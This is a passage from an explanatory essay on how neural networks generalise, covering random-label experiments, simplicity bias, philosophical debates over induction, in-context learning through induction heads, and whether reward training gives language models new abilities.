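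Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on the real labels, then trained the same network with the same settings after replacing every label with a random one. One photograph of a ship might now be labelled "frog" and another "deer".

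| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network learned the random labels perfectly, but on test images it did no better than chance (10%) because the labels had no relation to the images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks even fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with noise.

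So the assumptions can't be a limit on what the network can fit. The results also didn't depend much on the techniques developers use to discourage overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data). Adding cropped copies of the images and a penalty on large parameters raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The same network could memorise all of its training labels or find a rule that worked on most new images, and when the labels were real, it somehow found the rule. Many other parameter settings would have fitted the real labels equally well but failed on new images.

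### A preference for simple rules

The most popular explanation is that training tends to find simple rules among those that fit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, because it makes some rules less likely without excluding any. He illustrates it by fitting a curve to points:

y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅x¹⁵

A curve with this many terms can fit accidental variation in the data. Wilson adds a penalty on each coefficient that is steeper for higher powers of x. If the points lie on a straight line, the first two terms fit them and using the others would only add to the penalty, so the result is a straight line. If the points follow a complicated curve, the higher terms are still available to fit it. In Wilson's tests, the penalised curve did at least as well as both a simple curve and an unpenalised one, for every dataset size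 and level of complexity he tried. He also reports that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that involves no neural network, reproduces the random-label result.

A theorem shows how simplicity could make the difference between the two rows of the CIFAR10 table. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the learned rule, in a language chosen before seeing the data. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. If a rule fitted them all and took only 1,000 bits to write down, then with 99% confidence its error on new images would be below 8.4%. But a rule that fits 50,000 random labels has to encode those labels, which almost certainly takes about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a maximum error above 100%, which guarantees nothing.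 Real image classifiers need far more than 1,000 bits, so 8.4% is only an illustration. Still, Wilson reports that such bounds can be informative even for models with billions of parameters, because the trained models compress well.

Goldblum and colleagues tested directly whether language models assign higher probability to simpler sequences. They gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is (2 + i) × i for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer. GPT-3 could have learned this from human writing, where simple sequences are presumably common, so they also tested copies of GPT-2 with random parameters and no training. These produced strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 far more often than coin tosses would. Favoring repetition is far short of knowing arithmetic, but this bias can't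 have come from text.

They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on the results. Neighbouring pixels in these "images" were unrelated, so the networks' design for real images should have been useless or even harmful. The networks still generalised well, which suggests that part of their inductive bias is not specific to images.

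### Architecture and gradient descent

If networks do favour simple rules, the preference could come from the architecture or from gradient descent. If it comes from the architecture, most of the parameter settings that fit the training data also generalise, so gradient descent would not need to favour the ones that do. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using small image-recognition networks. They restricted every parameter to +1 or −1 and used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit the training images perfectly would reach each level of test accuracy. These are their results for handwritten digits, using a network with 75,958 parameters.

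| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical perfect fit | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

A parameter setting picked at random from all those that fit 600 training images would typically classify 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so much of the inductive bias must be in the architecture. Gradient descent adds to it, especially when there are few examples. Its advantage over random selection usually shrank with more data, but for a deeper network on the same digits, it grew from 8.3 percentage points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The networks were tiny and had unusual parameters, and Pakman and colleagues do not present them as a model of large-scale training.

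Gradient descent might contribute by keeping parameters small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of a network's parameters already strongly favours algorithmically simple rules. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, but Zhang and colleagues found that it made little difference to test accuracy. They also showed that gradient descent finds small parameters without a penalty in linear models, which are much simpler than deep networks. If something similar happens in deep networks, it would help explain why the penalty makes so little difference.

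### Why simple rules should be right

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that even if networks favour simple rules, this does not explain why simple rules should be right about new cases. The older theory had a theorem connecting a small model class to good generalisation, even if every rule in the class is complicated. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual rule. They think the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

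Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that bounds like the formula with K in it are useful only when the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. The random labels support this, because shuffling the labels makes the guarantee useless even though the network and the language stay the same. So simplicity bias can help explain why a network generalises, but the explanation also needs the fact that the network's data have simple patterns.

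One answer is that particular kinds of data have particular regularities. This is more modest than the claim that the whole world is simple, which has little support. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have distinctive statistics that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Some of the regularity may also come from people's decisions about what to measure and how to sort the data, although this applies less to text simply collected from the internet.

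On this view, a bias that suits one kind of data may not suit another. Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables. This fits the airline-delay experiment, in which image networks generalised from tables but were not necessarily the best models for that task.

### Learning "purely from data"

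A neural network never learns purely from data. Even one that starts without a grammar has an architecture, a range of starting parameters and a training method, which together determine which of countless possible generalisations it will reach. People often say that a network learned something purely from data, usually to contrast it with a program that follows hand-written rules, and that difference is real.

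People don't literally learn from examples alone either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald caution that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to exact rules for getting from data to conclusions, and everyday human reasoning may not follow such rules. But Sober's point about induction applies to anyone who draws conclusions beyond what they have observed. A person who notices the smell of the oatmeal and ignores the day of the week has already assumed something about what makes oatmeal taste good. She may well have learned this from earlier breakfasts, but she needed assumptions to learn from those too, and they can't all have come from experience. Children, like all learners, must therefore bring assumptions to language, and the dispute between Chomsky and his critics is about whether those assumptions are specific to grammar.

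## Whether training counts as induction

Philosophers mostly agree about what gradient descent does to a network's parameters but disagree about what kind of reasoning it resembles. They usually choose between two accounts of scientific method. Inductivists think general rules are derived from particular cases by a nearly mechanical procedure. Hypothetico-deductivists think someone has to propose a rule first, then deduce its predictions and check them against the cases.

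Every learner needs prior assumptions, so having some does not make a network's training hypothetico-deductive. Pietsch thinks it depends on what the assumptions are about. The developers of a language model choose its number of layers and nodes but build in nothing about English, so he counts its training as inductive. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since attention became popular partly because related words can be far apart in a text. But designing for that assumes much less about language than a grammar does.

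### Induction by difference-making

In enumerative induction, the most familiar kind, someone who sees more white swans becomes more confident that all swans are white. Pietsch thinks neural networks use a different kind, variational induction, which he traces back through John Stuart Mill and Francis Bacon to medieval philosophers. Variational induction depends on how varied the cases are, and it relies mainly on the method of difference.

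Suppose someone in an unfamiliar room wants to know which switch controls the ceiling light. She flips one switch, leaves the others alone, and the light comes on, so she can conclude that this switch makes a difference to the light. If she flips another and nothing happens, she can conclude that it is irrelevant, at least with the other switches as they are. Both inferences assume that nothing else relevant changed when she flipped the switch, an assumption Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition.

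He applies the same method to sentences like these, with the last word hidden:

In German, the English word "dog" is "Hund".
In French, the English word "dog" is "chien".

Before the hidden word, the sentences differ only in "German" and "French", so that difference explains why one ends in "Hund" and the other in "chien". If another sentence had "token" instead of "word" and still ended in "Hund", it would show that this change doesn't affect the ending. But if the only sentence to compare with the German one were "In French, the English token 'cat' is 'chat'", three words would have changed at once, and any of them could be responsible for the new ending.

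Pietsch argues that gradient descent finds the difference-makers without comparing sentences in pairs, because missing one raises the loss. A network that ignores the change from "German" to "French" has to give the same probabilities after both sentences. Its lowest possible average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches by giving "Hund" and "chien" a probability of 1/2 each. A network whose output depends on the language can bring the loss close to zero.

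However, a network can also reach a low loss by memorising sentences whole, and the experiments with random labels showed that networks are very good at memorising. A low loss therefore does not show that a network has found the right difference-makers. Pietsch answers that networks have to compress what they learn. The largest version of GPT-2, for example, represents each of its 50,257 tokens with only 1,600 numbers, which pushes it towards simple patterns that many sentences share. His account so depends on inductive bias as well as on varied data.

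He points out that developers usually delete repeated sentences from the training text, as evidence that variety matters more than repetition. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that this speeds up training and improves the models. But deleting copies is also consistent with learning by counting, because someone counting swans shouldn't count the same swan twice, and a copied web page is much like the same swan. Counting also matters because a model's probabilities settle near the frequencies in its training text. Training seems to combine the two kinds of induction. The network learns from varied text which contexts to treat differently, and repetition sets the probabilities within each context.

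### Causes from passive data

Pietsch also claims that this process recovers causal structure. In his example, rain makes a street wet, and people wearing raincoats coincide with wet streets 95% of the time. A network that predicts wet streets from rain alone is always right. Relying on raincoats would add mistakes, so training should teach the network to ignore them.

This works because the data include the rain. If the data covered only raincoats and streets, the best predictor of whether the streets are wet would use the raincoats. It would predict well until people wore raincoats for some reason other than rain, such as the council handing them out free on a dry day.

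The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed one of the standard mathematical treatments of causation, has long argued that passive observation cannot settle such questions by itself. He distinguishes the probability of a wet street when we *see* raincoats from its probability when we *make* people wear them:

P(wet | raincoats) and P(wet | do(raincoats))

Suppose the streets are wet on 95% of days when people wear raincoats, and it rains on 30% of all days. If rain causes both the raincoats and the wet streets, making everyone wear a raincoat doesn't affect the streets, so the probability that they are wet is still 30%. If raincoats somehow made streets wet, that probability could be 95%. Records of raincoats and streets alone fit both explanations equally well, however many we collect. To choose between them, we need an experiment or causal knowledge from elsewhere.

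Pietsch observes that language models don't carry out the calculations in Pearl's framework, so the framework can't explain how they learn about causes. This is a fair point about the learning process, but Pearl's objection is about what can be inferred from the data by any process. The homogeneity condition raises the same difficulty. The woman in the living room can keep the other switches still, and a medical trial can assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random, but the people who wrote the training text used no such controls.

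Unlike records of raincoats and puddles, text includes what people have found out about causes. A language model can learn from it that rain makes streets wet, and can learn from the reported results of experiments. Most people learned in much the same way that smoking causes cancer, without running a trial. Pearl's argument therefore doesn't rule out a language model learning a great deal about causes that people already understand, but it is a serious obstacle to discovering new ones from passive records.

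### Conjecture and refutation

Karl Popper based his philosophy of science on an asymmetry between proof and refutation. No number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes the claim. He concluded that scientists should propose bold hypotheses and try hard to refute them. They should also prefer simple hypotheses, because these are easier to refute. For example, the claim that a law is a straight line rules out more than the claim that it is a parabola.

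Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, find a similar pattern in training. They treat each setting of a network's parameters as a hypothesis h, which predicts a label for every possible input. Its empirical risk is its average loss over the n training examples:

R(h) = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

Each step of gradient descent replaces the current hypothesis h with a new one, h′. If the risk R(h′) is lower than R(h), the old hypothesis is refuted. This is closer to Imre Lakatos's revision of Popper's theory than to the original, because Lakatos held that scientists reject a hypothesis only once they have a better one. Because the risk is an average, a single mislabelled photograph can't refute a good hypothesis, just as Popper wanted refutations to rest on effects that others could reproduce. The architecture stays fixed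 throughout, like a telescope that astronomers trust while they test a theory with it. Gradient descent also tends to end up with small parameters, which Buchholz and Raidl take as a sign of a simple rule.

They admit that the resemblance is incomplete. Scientists design experiments to get new evidence that might refute a hypothesis, whereas a network usually learns from a fixed set of data. It is also unclear what would make one setting of the parameters bolder than another.

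Pietsch thinks this last problem is fatal. Popper's scientists use creativity and intuition to propose daring hypotheses and discard those that fail, whereas gradient descent makes slight changes to the current hypothesis. He adds that a preference for simple rules doesn't support Popper's side, because an inductive method can include one too.

Scientists don't always meet Popper's standard, though. Norton describes in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* how Einstein and a friend tested an early version of his theory of gravity in 1913. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. The new theory accounted for only 18 of them, but Einstein kept it for two more years.

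A better reason to side with Pietsch is where each new hypothesis comes from. Popper thought evidence could only test hypotheses, not supply them. In gradient descent, the network's errors on the examples determine which way each parameter moves and how far, so the data help produce the next hypothesis. The usual form of gradient descent doesn't check whether the new hypothesis is better. It takes a step calculated from a small batch of examples and goes on to the next batch, even if the average loss over all the examples has gone up. Developers do something more like conjecture and refutation when they try several designs and throw out the ones that do badly on held-out data.

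### The view that induction does not exist

Buchholz and Raidl don't deny that networks use induction, since they think falsification combines induction with deduction. Popper's stricter followers, who call themselves critical rationalists, say induction doesn't exist.

Miller (2018) argues in *Machine Guessing* that experience never shows a learner how to generalise from it. Suppose a monkey shakes a branch and a fig falls. It could conclude that shaking branches produces figs, that shaking this particular tree does, or that figs fall in the mornings. "Induction" is then only a label for countless different ways of generalising. The monkey has to guess which one is right, and later experience can only eliminate bad guesses. Miller accepts that learning machines may be impressive engineering, but calls their development "devoid of methodological significance".

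The no-free-lunch theorems support Miller's claim that experience alone does not determine which generalisation to draw. But once a developer has chosen an architecture and a training method, a network has a definite procedure for getting from data to predictions. Miller replies that the choice of procedure was itself a guess. Most people who say that networks learn inductively could agree that it was.

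Popper himself allowed for machines of this kind. In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Masrani quotes a passage in which Popper imagines coloured metal balls rolling out of a pipe. A machine with a magnetic needle, a colour detector and some counters could discover that steel balls always come in threes. Popper says that it would be learning from experience, but only because its builders had arranged a world that suited its inductive rule. The machine could not find out by induction whether its world was suitable. Masrani thinks machine learning is in exactly this situation, since people choose the datasets. That seems right for a set of labelled photographs, but less obviously so for the internet, which nobody arranged for a learner.

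Donald Gillies, who recalls in *Popper and computer induction* (2001) that he started out as a graduate student in Popper's department, disagreed with Miller. He came to think that machine learning had rehabilitated induction.

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, try to reconcile Popper's views with machine learning. They accept "statistical" induction, which estimates from a sample how common white swans are, but say it yields only useful rules of thumb. They say there is no "Baconian" induction, which would justify the conclusion that all swans are white. They think deep learning works mainly because it resembles evolution. Gradient descent tries out parameter settings and keeps the better ones, and developers do the same with designs.

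One of their own counterexamples shows how little can depend on this description. Suppose we want the line y = wx that best fits the points (1, 1) and (2, 3), in the sense of having the smallest squared errors. There is a formula that gives the answer without any trial and error:

w = (1×1 + 2×3) / (1² + 2²) = 7/5 = 1.4

We could also use gradient descent. With half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, the slope is 5w − 7. If we start from w = 0 and repeatedly subtract 0.1 times the slope, w becomes 0.7, then 1.05, then 1.225, and so on towards 1.4. Although the first method calculates the answer and gradient descent varies and selects, both learn the same line from the same data.

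Masrani also complains that the evolutionary description is loose enough to fit nearly any algorithm. In the same exchange, Nielson says he saw the conflict between Popper and machine learning as purely linguistic, and Elton says they never meant to deny that inductive methods exist.

Norton thinks Popper went wrong at the start, when he accepted Hume's argument that nobody can justify induction and concluded that science must be able to do without it. According to Norton, science plainly relies on induction. Darwin, for example, argued that a false theory would hardly explain so many facts so well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a finding "virtually certain" if it judges the probability to be at least 99%, whereas Popper denied that evidence could make a theory even probable.

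Norton's most damaging objection, which comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is that if all we can say for a theory is that nobody has refuted it yet, we have no reason to act on its predictions. By this argument, a strict Popperian has no reason to expect Graham's spam filter to work tomorrow. The filter did well on past mail, and a filter with random word probabilities would have done badly, but treating either fact as evidence about tomorrow's mail is induction.

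Norton holds that no universal rule of induction exists, and that each inductive inference depends on facts about its subject. Darwin could reason from pigeon breeding to natural selection because animals inherit traits in both cases. This view resembles Sober's reply to Hume, and it fits machine learning well, since a bias that works for photographs may not work for tables. It also accommodates a point that Popper got right. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) points out that the error rate of Solomonoff's predictor on the first billion cases is no guide to the next billion, unless we make further assumptions. For Norton, those assumptions would be facts about the particular data.

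### Explanations and abduction

Some critics accept that machines learn inductively and argue that this is why they can't be intelligent. The physicist David Deutsch follows Popper in seeing scientific theories as "bold conjectures", according to the introduction to his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Nielson and Elton borrow Deutsch's idea that good explanations have "reach", meaning they apply far beyond the cases that prompted them. They say that statistical models have no reach. In sixteenth-century Europe, a perfectly random sample of swans would have been entirely white because black swans lived in Australia. Nobody could have learned from that sample that location mattered.

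Erik Larson, a computer scientist, made a related argument in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He holds that ordinary intelligence depends on abduction, which neither deduction nor induction can replace. In his view, machine learning is induction, so more of it won't produce general intelligence, and nobody knows how to program abduction. He takes these three categories from Peirce, whom Miller quotes as calling abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea".

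But how a system learned something doesn't determine what kind of reasoning it can do. Subtraction is deduction, and a network can learn a procedure for subtraction from examples. Likewise, a network trained on text that includes many diagnoses, repair manuals and detective stories might learn to propose explanations. Current chatbots do propose them. If someone mentions fresh loaves on the table and flour on the counter, a chatbot will suggest that somebody has been baking.

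Larson could answer that this explanation is a cliché. Systems that write and test their own hypotheses are harder for him to dismiss. Some agents work out an unfamiliar game by writing its rules as a program, comparing the program's predictions with what happens, and rewriting the program when its predictions are wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which describes machine learning as automated induction, argues that induction has to be combined with experimental testing and rational belief revision. Larson might reasonably say that this combination is no longer just induction. But the hypotheses still come from a model that learned from data, and he thought such learning couldn't supply them.

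His argument is stronger as a claim about how good the guesses are. Peirce said abduction "merely offers suggestions", and a program that strung words together at random could do that. The hard part is suggesting the right explanation reasonably early, out of countless possible ones. Peirce could not say why people manage this, so his theory gives no reason to think a trained network can't.

### What the method limits

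Much of the dispute is about what "induction" means. If it means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones without a guarantee, then training a network and using it to predict new text is induction. Popper denied that observations could justify a general law or make it probable, but a developer can agree with him about that and still train the same network.

The disagreement about what such a method can learn is substantive, and it helps to separate the limits of induction from the limits of the data. A follower of Popper who never left Europe could have boldly conjectured that some swans are black, but she would have had to go to Australia to find one, and so would an inductivist. Similarly, an experiment would settle the question about the raincoats for either of them. Such limits of the data affect any learner restricted to a fixed set of observations, and they loosen once a system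 can run its own experiments.

It is less clear whether a system that learned from human writing can come up with a fundamentally new explanation. Deutsch doesn't rule it out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

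One test would be to train a model only on text from before November 1915, tell it about the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Success would refute the claim that learning from data can't lead to new explanations. Failure would be harder to interpret, since nearly every physicist of the time had the same evidence and failed too.

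## Learning from examples in the prompt and from reward

In the Mercury test, the model would read about the 43 arcseconds in its prompt, after pretraining, and would learn about the problem without any change to its parameters. Today's leading models also go through a later stage of training in which they attempt problems and receive a reward for correct answers. The phrase "trained on data" covers both kinds of learning as well as pretraining, although they work differently and raise different doubts about how much a model can learn.

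### Picking up a rule from the prompt

Suppose someone gives a language model this prompt:

cat 2 → cat cat stop  
moon 3 → moon moon moon stop  
tea 1 → tea stop  
river 2 →

A capable model will probably continue with "river river stop", even though this made-up rule is unlikely to appear in its training text. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or experience in its input, with no change to its parameters. The model will not retain the rule in a new conversation.

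In-context learning is also induction, because the three examples don't guarantee the fourth. A rule that ends five-letter words with "go" instead of "stop" would fit them equally well. Preferring the simpler rule requires an inductive bias, much of which the model presumably got from pretraining.

The examples needn't be this tidy. Models generally predict a text better the more of it they have seen. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, had earlier found a mechanism that does a simple version of this learning and named it the induction head.

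Suppose a story introduces a character called Dorvik Pell, and each name is one token. Attention works through many units called heads, several in each layer. A head in an early layer copies some information about the previous token into each token's vector, so the vector for "Pell" records that "Dorvik" came before it. When "Dorvik" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to find "Pell" and raises the score of "Pell" as the next token. Because this takes two layers, models with only one don't have induction heads.

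The same steps work for a name that never occurred in training, since they don't rely on a stored table of phrases. The term "induction head" comes from the resemblance to inductive reasoning, as in the inference that "Pell" followed "Dorvik" once, so it will probably do so again. This is enumerative induction, sometimes from a single case.

But literal copying would get the made-up rule wrong. After the last arrow, it would favour "cat", "moon" and "tea", because those words followed the earlier arrows. The model has to match a more abstract pattern, in which each arrow is followed by the first word of its line. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads also seem to complete looser patterns like this, and they suggest that such heads may account for most in-context learning.

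Their evidence is strong for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. Early in training, induction heads appeared at the same time as most of the in-context learning ability, and when the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, in-context learning improved at that point instead. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment on newer models, which had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. With every induction head disabled, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so larger models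 may also have other ways of doing the task.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how training produces these heads, using a simplified network and task. The time until a head formed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

### Recognising an old task or learning a new one

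Perhaps a model learns nothing from a prompt except which of its old tasks to perform. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, pretraining gives the model a stock of tasks, and the examples make some of them more probable than others:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

The first factor on the right is how common the task was in training, and the second is how well the task predicts the examples. The model then answers using the most probable tasks.

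Suppose a model was trained on only two tasks, multiplying a number by 2 and multiplying it by 5. The tasks were equally common, and the answers contained random noise with a variance of 1. The prompt shows 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, which suggests multiplying by 3. The squared errors add up to 1 + 4 = 5 for doubling and 4 + 16 = 20 for multiplying by 5, so doubling is e^((20 − 5)/2), or about 1,800, times as probable. For the input 4, a model that only chooses between its old tasks will answer about 8, while a model that has learned the new rule will answer 12.

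Raventós and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They trained networks on prompts made of inputs and outputs from a set of numerical rules, varying the number of rules but keeping the total number of training prompts the same. Networks trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like an ideal Bayesian choosing among those rules, and they failed on new ones. Networks trained on enough rules could solve new ones too. For small networks the threshold was about 2,900 rules, above which they learned much as they would have from an unlimited supply of rules.

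A defender of the Bayesian account could say that these networks were still Bayesian but had come to treat every rule of that type as possible. This seems right, but the defender then has to accept that a network can solve tasks outside its training set. The new tasks were very similar to the old ones, since only the numbers in the rule had changed.

Researchers later studied rules made of several parts. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented tasks, so that it learned to infer the rules of a new mini-language from a few examples. According to Millière and Buckner, it matched human accuracy and made some of the same mistakes as people. Critics replied, most recently in 2025, that it fails on trivial variations and can't handle more repetitions than its training included, which would be like mastering "moon 3" but failing on "moon 6".

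*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies a related difficulty. Even if the prompt contains examples of each simple task and of their combination, a model has to recognise that the new task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. If each of three steps could follow any of 100 rules, there would be a million combinations, too many to learn one by one.

Models can infer new rules from a prompt, at least when the rules rearrange or adjust something familiar. Puzzles and games with unstated rules are a harder test of this ability.

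### One round of reward training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and its developers' program adjusts it towards what earned reward. For language models, developers often use problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a typical round. The model writes several answers to a question, a checking program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and a gradient step makes the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.

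A popular method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each incorrect one. The gradient step changes the probabilities of the tokens in each answer roughly in proportion to A.

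The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. Millière and Buckner warn that the reasoning a model writes out before answering can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, A is zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems a model would have to learn from to go beyond its present abilities.

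### Self-play without human examples

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go from reward, without any human games as examples. It was given the rules, started with more or less random play, competed against itself and learned from the results. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the best-known case of a system that trained from scratch and came to beat human experts. Self-play also avoids the problem of all-wrong answers, because one player wins even when both are beginners.

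Language models can't easily start this way. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at every step. A network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct proof by chance, so it would have no reward to learn from. According to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, pretraining solves this problem because a pretrained model writes sensible enough answers to earn some rewards, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it would have written anyway. They think this may be why reward training has not taken language models past their starting abilities the way it did with Go programs.

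### Whether reward training adds abilities

Researchers agree that reward training improves scores, but they disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving the base model (the model before reward training) many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

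pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The results below are for a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics held out of its reward training.

| Steps of reward training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
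| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reward training, the model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but it could solve fewer of the problems when given many attempts. Given many attempts at a 30-question competition from 2024, another version of this model solved 19 problems after reward training, all of them among the 23 that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues found much the same for code and problems with pictures. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did expand what a model could solve, which they took as a sign that the limit came from reward training.

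Other experiments had similar results, at least for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions, where the base model's disadvantage shrank as the number of attempts increased toward 256. The facts were presumably in the network already, and reward training made them easier to retrieve.

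Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is, though. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the benefit of reward training on one mathematics competition fell from 8.3% at 8 attempts to 1.2% at 128, but attributes this partly to the format, since every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Random guessing would find the right answer within 128 attempts about 12% of the time. On coding problems, which are very hard to pass by luck, reward training still gave a gain of 5% at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

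The interpretation also depends on what counts as an ability. A model that goes from 10% to 28% on one attempt has become more reliable, and so more skilled, even if the base model could already produce every solution occasionally. A student who gets the right answer once in 256 attempts hasn't learned the material, particularly if somebody else has to tell her which answer was right. The results of Yue and colleagues count against the claim that their models learned to solve new problems, but not against the claim that they learned something.

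### Longer training and new combinations

Some researchers replied that the training had been too short. The ProRL project trained a model with rewards for thousands of steps, and its researchers argued that this enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts. The trained model's progress stalled after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted it by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512.

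Their mathematical analysis also suggests how reward training could lose solutions. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when a round makes some answers more probable, a correct answer that the model didn't write in that round can become less probable. This might explain the decline in the right-hand column of the table. The model misses fewer correct answers when it makes more attempts per round, but Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 attempts to 32 wasn't enough for the trained model to catch up with the base model.

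Yuan and colleagues instead controlled what the model knew. They taught it a set of functions that transform strings of letters, with uninformative names such as "func_16", and then used reward training on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve these problems and ones with longer chains than any in its reward training. The reward training also helped with a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Reward training on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them either, so it had to practise at least some combinations.

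Some results were weaker. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reward training extended a model's ability to combine skills only if the model had first seen some worked examples of combining them.

Qu (2026) argues convincingly in *Primitives and Paths* that much of this disagreement arises because the result depends on whether the model ever succeeds during training. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 47210 becomes 72104, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry, so 72104 becomes 02104. The models could do each operation almost perfectly. Some also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of the two combined. All the models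 then had the same reward training on combinations.

| Model | Combined examples | One attempt, before and after | Within 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Without any combined examples, the Qwen model learned nothing from reward training. Gemma had seemed equally unable to solve the problems beforehand, but its records showed that it could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. In the second row, reward training more than doubled the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, an increase that Yue and colleagues did not find. In the third row, the model could already solve most of the problems, and reward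 training mainly made it more reliable.

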